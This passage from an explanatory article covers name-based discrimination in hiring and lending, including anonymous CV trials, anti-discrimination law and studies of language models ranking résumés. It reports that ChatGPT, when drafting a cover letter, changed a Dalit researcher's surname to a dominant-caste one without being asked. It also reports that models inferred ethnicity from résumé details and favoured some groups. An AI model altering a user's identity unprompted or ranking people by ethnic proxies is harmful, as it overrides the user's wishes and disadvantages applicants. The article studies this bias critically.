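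The recommendations were also more biased than those most recent chatbots would produce. Wilson and colleagues based their "moderate" level of bias on models that rank résumés by text similarity. At that level, the recommendations for high-status jobs favoured White candidates over Black ones 83.5% of the time. Gao and colleagues found far smaller racial gaps in chatbots. Wilson and colleagues' experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of names, because most résumés mentioned a student group such as a Black Student Union.

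Taking an implicit association test first, which uses reaction times to measure how strongly people link race with status, made participants 13% more likely to select candidates who went against the stereotype for the job. But participants sometimes followed the AI's biased recommendations even when they thought them poor or unimportant, so telling reviewers to be sceptical may not be enough.

### When judging people by their names is illegal

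Few laws mention names, so an applicant rejected because of their name usually has to show that the name was linked to a characteristic the law protects. In the United States, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers race, colour, religion, sex and national origin. The federal guidelines on national origin discrimination specifically include rejecting an applicant because their name is associated with a national origin group.

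An employer that discriminates is still liable if its guess about the group was right on average. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled that Los Angeles could not make its female employees pay more into their pensions than men, even though women live longer on average. By the same reasoning, an employer breaks the law if it rejects a Black applicant because of accurate statistics about Black applicants, just as it would if it rejected them out of dislike. Economists call the first statistical discrimination and the second taste-based discrimination, but the distinction matters much less in court than in research.

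Title VII also prohibits practices that have a disparate impact, unless the employer can show that they are job-related and necessary for the business. In April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to give such cases low priority, but applicants can still sue, as Mobley has. Some states are making it harder for employers to blame the software. Mills reports that Connecticut's SB 5, in effect since October 2026, stops employers from citing their use of AI as a defence against a discrimination claim.

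Legal protection against caste discrimination is patchier. India's constitution forbids it in public employment, but not in private firms like the call centres and software companies in the Delhi experiment. Britain's Equality Act 2010 doesn't list caste, although an appeal tribunal decided in 2014 that caste could sometimes count as ethnic origin. No US federal statute names caste either, so a Dalit applicant there would have to argue that it is a form of race, religion or national origin. Seattle explicitly banned caste discrimination in 2023.

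Class and family standing are unprotected in many places, including under Title VII and the Equality Act. A law firm in New York or London that preferred Cabots to Clarks because the name sounded rich would probably be acting legally if both applicants were White. Its legal position would be weaker if this preference excluded most Black applicants, since that could be a disparate impact. France's Labour Code goes much further and lists family name as a prohibited ground alongside origin and place of residence, so an applicant there needn't show that the name was a proxy for another protected trait. Chile's Labour Code prohibits discrimination based on social origin and socioeconomic situation, which should cover an employer who favours an Errázuriz for the family's standing.

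### The credit rule and the EU's AI Act

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate by race, national origin, sex and several other traits. For decades Regulation B, which sets out the details, allowed for claims about unintended disparities. In 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau changed the regulation so that such disparities no longer count as discrimination under the Act. Lenders still may not treat people differently because of race or deliberately use a proxy for it.

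A lender that told its staff to charge people called Washington more because the surname is common among Black Americans would clearly still be breaking the law. It is less clear whether a lender breaks the law if its language model does the same thing without anyone intending it. The borrower could argue that the lender treats identical applications differently because of a racial signal, and the lender could answer that it never chose to use one. If the gap came from postcodes instead, it would look like an ordinary unintended disparity, which the regulation no longer covers. The case against Ally, the car lender, relied on this kind of disparity and would be hard to bring under the new rule. Mortgage borrowers could instead use the Fair Housing Act, which the Supreme Court held in 2015 covers disparate impact.

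The European Union's AI Act instead regulates systems before anyone complains. It classes AI that filters job applications, evaluates candidates or assesses people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Developers will have to examine their training data for biases that could lead to discrimination, keep records and design the system so that people can oversee it. The Act also says those overseers should be aware of the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, the problem Wilson and colleagues found.

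These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment in force since July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for hiring and credit systems, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Europe's ordinary discrimination laws already apply to decisions made with AI. The Act's high-risk list covers systems that price life and health insurance but not car insurance, so a program that quoted drivers different prices for different surnames would fall outside these duties even after 2027.

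## What happens when names are hidden or changed

Employers can remove names from applications before anyone reads them, so that names don't influence who gets an interview. In trials, minority applicants got more interviews in Gothenburg and more jobs in Helsinki, but they did worse in France. An exercise with Australian public servants suggests that they would do worse there too.

### The French trial

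France passed a law requiring anonymous applications in 2006 but never enforced it. In 2009 the government launched a voluntary scheme through Pôle Emploi, the public employment service. *Unintended Effects of Anonymous Résumés* (Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon, 2015) evaluated the scheme as a randomised experiment.

J-PAL's *Discrimination in Hiring and Anonymous CVs in France (CV Anonymes)* describes an experiment in which Pôle Emploi invited firms with more than 50 employees that had asked it to pre-screen applicants for a job lasting over three months. Of these firms, 62% agreed to take part, for a total of 1,005. For each vacancy, an agent selected suitable applicants. The firm then received, at random, either their ordinary résumés or versions without the name, address, sex, nationality, age, photograph and family details.

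Minority candidates' interview rate was 2.4 percentage points lower than other candidates' with ordinary résumés and 13 points lower with anonymous ones. The gap in hiring widened by 3.7 points. Firms held as many interviews as before, so the interviews minority candidates lost went to others. According to *Anonymous CVs don't work*, a newspaper report on the early results in The Connexion, minority candidates' chance of an interview fell from one in 10 to one in 22, while other candidates' chance rose from one in eight to one in six. The minority group included people from poor neighbourhoods as well as people of foreign origin, so hiding addresses may have mattered as much as hiding names.

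Behaghel and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that the participating firms had volunteered, and with ordinary résumés they were more likely to interview and hire minority candidates than the firms that had declined to take part. Anonymity therefore stopped some relatively well-disposed employers from acting on their goodwill.

The other explanation is that a name and address can put a weak record in context. The participating firms gave less weight to interrupted work histories when the candidate was from a minority, presumably because they knew that such candidates have more trouble finding work. Hiding the name could then hurt these candidates. Suppose, in the invented example of the Hales and Motts, that a two-year gap in employment means 10 points less skill for a Hale, who had plenty of jobs to apply for, but only 2 points less for a Mott, who had few. An employer who sees the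 names can make the right deduction for each. If 80% of the applicants with such gaps are Hales and the employer can't see the names, the best guess is to deduct 8.4 points from everyone with a gap (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2), which is 6.4 points too many for each Mott.

The experiment assigned anonymous résumés to firms at random, so the result is good evidence about firms like those that took part. It is weak evidence about the 38% that declined, where minority candidates had more to gain from anonymity. The French government abandoned the policy in 2015 without testing it on those firms.

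### When managers can't opt out

Helsinki's city government made anonymous hiring compulsory for 13 job titles between February and December 2020. In *Anatomy of An Anonymous Hiring Pilot*, Kanninen, Kiviholma and Virkola (2023) compared changes in hiring for those jobs with changes in hiring for the city's other jobs. Managers chose whom to interview from summaries that left out the applicant's name, address, age, language skills and place of study. The summaries gave the length of each person's work experience but no dates. Managers saw the full files only after sending the interview invitations.

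The economists estimate that the scheme eliminated the hiring gap between applicants with Finnish and foreign-sounding names. The effect on hiring was at least as large as the effect on interviews, so managers don't seem to have returned to their old preferences after meeting applicants. The new employees stayed as long and earned as much as people hired in the usual way. If names had helped managers judge skill, hiding them should have led to worse matches.

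This estimate is based on small numbers. During the pilot, the 13 job titles had 99 vacancies, 2,773 applicants and 62 hires. Only about 7% of the city's applicants had foreign-sounding names. At that rate, the pilot would have had roughly 190 such applicants, and perhaps four or five would have been hired if they did as well as everyone else. One or two different hiring decisions could have changed the estimate noticeably. The pilot also left out nurses and other staff whom the city struggled to recruit.

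Some evidence from research evaluation suggests that evaluators lose little by not seeing names. CEPR's *What hiding applicant names reveals about discrimination in evaluations* (2025) reports that hiding researchers' names reduced the score gaps linked to the rank of their institutions, and that the scores still predicted future citations and publications as well as when names were visible.

Advertising the Helsinki jobs as anonymous attracted more applications, but most of the additional ones were not from the people the city hoped to reach. The share of women rose and the share of applicants with foreign-sounding names fell. After accounting for these changes, the estimated effect on the number of hires with such names was still positive, but too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

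After the pilot, Helsinki let managers choose whether to hide names. Those who hid them differed systematically from those who didn't, which had not been the case when hiding names was compulsory. This makes the French explanation about volunteers more believable, although the Helsinki data can't show whether the managers who opted in were more or less biased than the others.

In an earlier Swedish trial, two city districts in Gothenburg had applicants fill in a form without identifying details between October 2004 and June 2006, while a third district kept its usual procedure. Åslund and Nordström Skans (2007), in *Do anonymous job application procedures level the playing field?*, followed 3,529 applicants for 109 jobs. They found that sex and region of origin affected the chance of an interview under the usual procedure but not under the anonymous one, so women and people of non-Western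 origin both gained. Women also received more job offers, but non-Western applicants did not.

Discrimination against immigrants may have moved to the interview, where applicants can't hide an accent, but Eurofound, an EU agency that studies working conditions, cautions that the estimates are too uncertain to establish this. The districts also weren't chosen at random. In the comparison district, 48% of residents were foreign-born, against 15% and 28% in the other two. Its personnel office disliked anonymous applications because it thought they would hinder its efforts to recruit a diverse staff. If its managers shared that aim, they probably discriminated less than managers elsewhere, and the study would understate the benefit of anonymity.

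Germany's anti-discrimination agency ran a trial with eight employers from 2010. It adds less evidence because the employers had volunteered, as in France, and the trial wasn't randomised. *Anonymous job applications and hiring discrimination* (Rinne, 2014) recommends a standard form without personal details, like Gothenburg's, as an efficient way to make applications anonymous.

### Public servants who favoured minorities

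*Going blind to see more clearly* (Hiscox, Oliver and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment in which more than 2,100 Australian public servants each shortlisted five of 16 invented candidates for a senior post. One group saw numbered CVs without names. The other two groups saw the same CVs with names, but a candidate called Gary Richards in one group was called Wendy Richards in the other.

Reviewers were 2.9% more likely to shortlist a CV with a woman's name than the same CV without a name, and 3.2% less likely if it had a man's name. These effects are small. For an average candidate, who had a 31% chance of being shortlisted, a 2.9% increase raises that chance to about 32%. Minority men were 5.8% more likely to be shortlisted when their identity was visible, and minority women were 8.6% more likely. In this setting, hiding names would slightly reduce the number of women and minority candidates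 on shortlists.

The largest effect, an increase of 22.2%, was for an Indigenous woman, and it was the only statistically significant result for an individual minority candidate. Her CV identified her as Indigenous through a ticked box rather than her name. The evidence that these reviewers favoured Indian, Chinese or Middle Eastern names is therefore much weaker than it appears from the headline figures.

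The reviewers knew they were taking part in a study, which may have made them more careful to be fair. The researchers tried to check for this by excluding the few who seemed to have guessed that it was about bias, and the results didn't change. But reviewers could have been more careful without guessing the exact topic, and because the shortlist was hypothetical, their choices had no real consequences.

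The averages also concealed large differences between reviewers. Human resources staff were 41.4% more likely to shortlist minority women when they could identify them, while some agencies showed no significant preference. An employer could run the same exercise on its own recruiters before deciding whether to hide names. Hiding names should help minority applicants if those recruiters mark minority names down, but will hurt them if the recruiters mark those names up.

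### What applicants do themselves

Many applicants hide or change their names themselves. *Racial Discrimination and White First Name Adoption* cites research showing that by 1930 a third of immigrants who became US citizens had replaced their first names with ones more common among Americans. Today some Black and Asian job seekers in the United States also leave ethnic clubs and awards off their résumés. Kang, DeCelles, Tilcsik and Jun (2016) tested the effect of such changes in *Whitened Résumés*, using fictitious applications for 1,600 American jobs. When they altered both the first name and the activities, callbacks rose from 10% to about 25% for Black applicants and from 11.5% to 21% for Asian applicants. Employers who advertised their commitment to diversity were no more welcoming to the unaltered résumés than other employers were.

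Software can change a name without being asked. The India Forum's *Algorithms Don't Need Your Surname to Guess Your Caste. That's a Problem* (2026) reports that when ChatGPT drafted an academic cover letter for the researcher Dhiraj Singha, it changed the surname to Sharma, which is far more common among dominant castes in Indian universities.

The Australian experiment on Chinese names is especially useful because it separates the effect of the first name from that of the surname. In 2013, three economists sent 4,702 résumés for 1,334 entry-level jobs in Sydney and Melbourne. All the applicants had studied in Australia, and their voicemail greetings were in Australian accents.

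| First name | Surname | Interview offers |
|---|---|---|
| English | English | 12.0% |
| English | Chinese | 8.2% |
| Chinese | Chinese | 4.3% |

The first two groups had the same first names, so the 3.8-point difference between them comes from the surname. Replacing a Chinese first name with an English one closed about half of the total gap, roughly as much as an extra honours year at university would have. In administrative jobs, applicants with an English first name and a Chinese surname did about as well as those with fully English names, but in graduate jobs a gap remained.

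In Oreopoulos's Canadian experiment, by contrast, an English first name did not detectably help applicants with Chinese surnames. The Australian applicants were new graduates and school leavers with hardly any work experience, so recruiters may have had more reason to look for clues in a first name. This is only a guess, because the experiments also differed in country, year and type of job.

In an experiment with invented applicants, the researchers assign the names, so any differences between people who adopt English first names and people who don't can't bias the comparison. Those differences can still explain why employers respond to the names. Records from a large Australian university showed that students with a Chinese surname and an English first name tended to have better academic results and different parental backgrounds from those with fully Chinese names. The group with fully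 Chinese names included both high-achieving local students and lower-achieving international ones. The economists conclude that employers were discriminating statistically. Prejudice could also play a part, since a recruiter who dislikes Chinese applicants might mind one less if the first name sounds familiar.

If an English first name works as a signal, its benefit depends on who else uses one. Recruiters would learn nothing from it if every student with a Chinese surname adopted one. While only some do, those who keep their Chinese first names may look even less local than before.

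Real changes of surname are harder to study because nobody assigns them at random. Arai and Thoursie (2009) studied immigrants in Sweden who took Swedish-sounding surnames. *Racial Discrimination and White First Name Adoption* summarises their findings as a substantial increase in income for those who changed their surnames, compared with those who kept them. Comparing changes in income instead of levels removes the effect of anything constant about a person, such as schooling completed abroad, but not the effect of timing. Someone who has just finished a Swedish course may change surname before looking for better work, and would have earned more anyway. The experiments avoid this problem, but they measure only interviews, not earnings.

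### Screening software and the rest of the file

Removing the name from a file can leave other details that reveal the same information. An essay in The India Forum points out that an Indian application may still contain an address, a school, a father's occupation and gaps in employment, all of which are linked to caste. The essay argues that software trained on past hiring will infer caste from these details, but it doesn't measure how accurately.

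Deleting surnames from a model's training data reduces bias against a surname group a lot if the remaining details are weak clues to the surname, but hardly at all if they are strong ones. Suppose recruiters used to mark every Mott down by 5 points. There are equal numbers of Hales and Motts, and 80% of Motts but only 20% of Hales live in the east of the city. A firm deletes the surnames and trains a model on the recruiters' old scores. Because four in five applicants in the east were Motts, the model learns to deduct 4 points from everyone there. It deducts 1 point from everyone in the west. The average Mott now loses 3.4 points and the average Hale 1.6, so the gap has shrunk from 5 points to 1.8, partly because Hales now lose points too, especially those in the east. If the remaining details identified the surname group correctly 97% of the time instead of 80%, the gap would still be 4.4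 points.

*Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026) used résumés with no names but strong clues to ethnicity and gender. The researchers had a language model write one résumé for each of 100 real job advertisements from Singapore. They then made 40 versions of each résumé by adding languages, school activities, volunteering and hobbies typical of Chinese, Malay, Indian or White men or women. Including the originals, they tested 4,100 résumés on 18 models.

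The models identified ethnicity almost perfectly, scoring from 0.925 to 0.997 on a measure where 1 means every classification is right. For Gemini 3 Flash, a line of languages such as "English, Mandarin, Hokkien" was enough on its own. The researchers conclude that language matters most, but they always removed the languages last, so they never tested a résumé that left out languages and kept the other details. From such a résumé, the models could probably still easily identify the ethnicity of a volunteer at a mosque or a member of an Indian dance club.

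The researchers then had each model choose between a résumé with these details and the same résumé without them. The details usually helped candidates of every ethnicity, but they helped some more than others. The gap in win rates between the best- and worst-treated of the eight groups averaged 6.5 percentage points. Chinese men usually came first, while Malay and Indian candidates tended to come last. Chance alone would produce some gap, but the models ranked the groups too similarly for chance to explain the results.

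The models might have been rewarding skills instead of ethnicity, since one Chinese man's résumé could mention a robotics club and another's a chess club. To check, Tan and colleagues ran four of the models on résumés that differed only in the languages listed. The version with Chinese languages won most often in all four, though the gap ranged from 13.3 points for GPT-5-mini to a trivial 0.8 for a small Mistral model. None of the advertisements required a language, but about three-quarters of Singapore's residents are Chinese, so Mandarin could reasonably count as a useful skill for an account manager or a waiter.

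The added details were deliberately stereotypical, so real résumés should reveal less. The study also had no versions with names, so it can't show how much removing names would have narrowed the total gap.

Asking the models to explain their choices didn't reliably reduce the gap. It shrank in nine models and grew in the other nine, and the average rose slightly, from 6.5 to 7.2 points. In a separate scoring test with four models, adding the instruction "Identical candidates should receive identical scores" barely reduced the gaps.

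### What the alternatives need and what they miss

Hiding more of the file is one response. Helsinki's managers couldn't see places of study or languages, and in the Singapore study a list of languages alone was enough to reveal ethnicity. But a city that needs a Somali-speaking youth worker has to know who speaks Somali, and hiding useful facts makes it harder for good applicants to stand out. The table compares this approach with four others.

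| Approach | What it needs | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Hide names and other clues | Someone to clean every file before a person or model reads it | Any clues that remain, and bias at the interview |
| Add better information about individuals | A test or work sample that is about equally reliable for every group | Dislike, and real skill gaps that come from unequal schooling |
| Instruct the model | A sentence in the prompt | Often part of the gap, as in the loan tests |
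| Edit the model's internals | Access to the model, and knowledge of which associations to look for | Associations that nobody looked for |
| Test outcomes by group | Enough applicants, and a record of their groups | The gap itself, until the employer acts on the result |

A work sample lets a strong applicant with an interrupted career prove their ability, whereas an anonymous résumé, as the French trial makes clear, shows only the interruption. The work sample also gives the employer less reason to rely on the name. But work samples are too expensive to give to a thousand applicants, so a firm will usually have to shortlist some of them from their résumés first.

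Testing outcomes is the only approach in the table that can show whether the others have worked, and careless anonymity can make such testing impossible. An employer that permanently deletes names and never asks applicants about their background cannot find out whether people from different backgrounds fare differently under its new procedure. Helsinki hid names from its managers but kept them on file, and Kanninen and colleagues used them to measure the gap.
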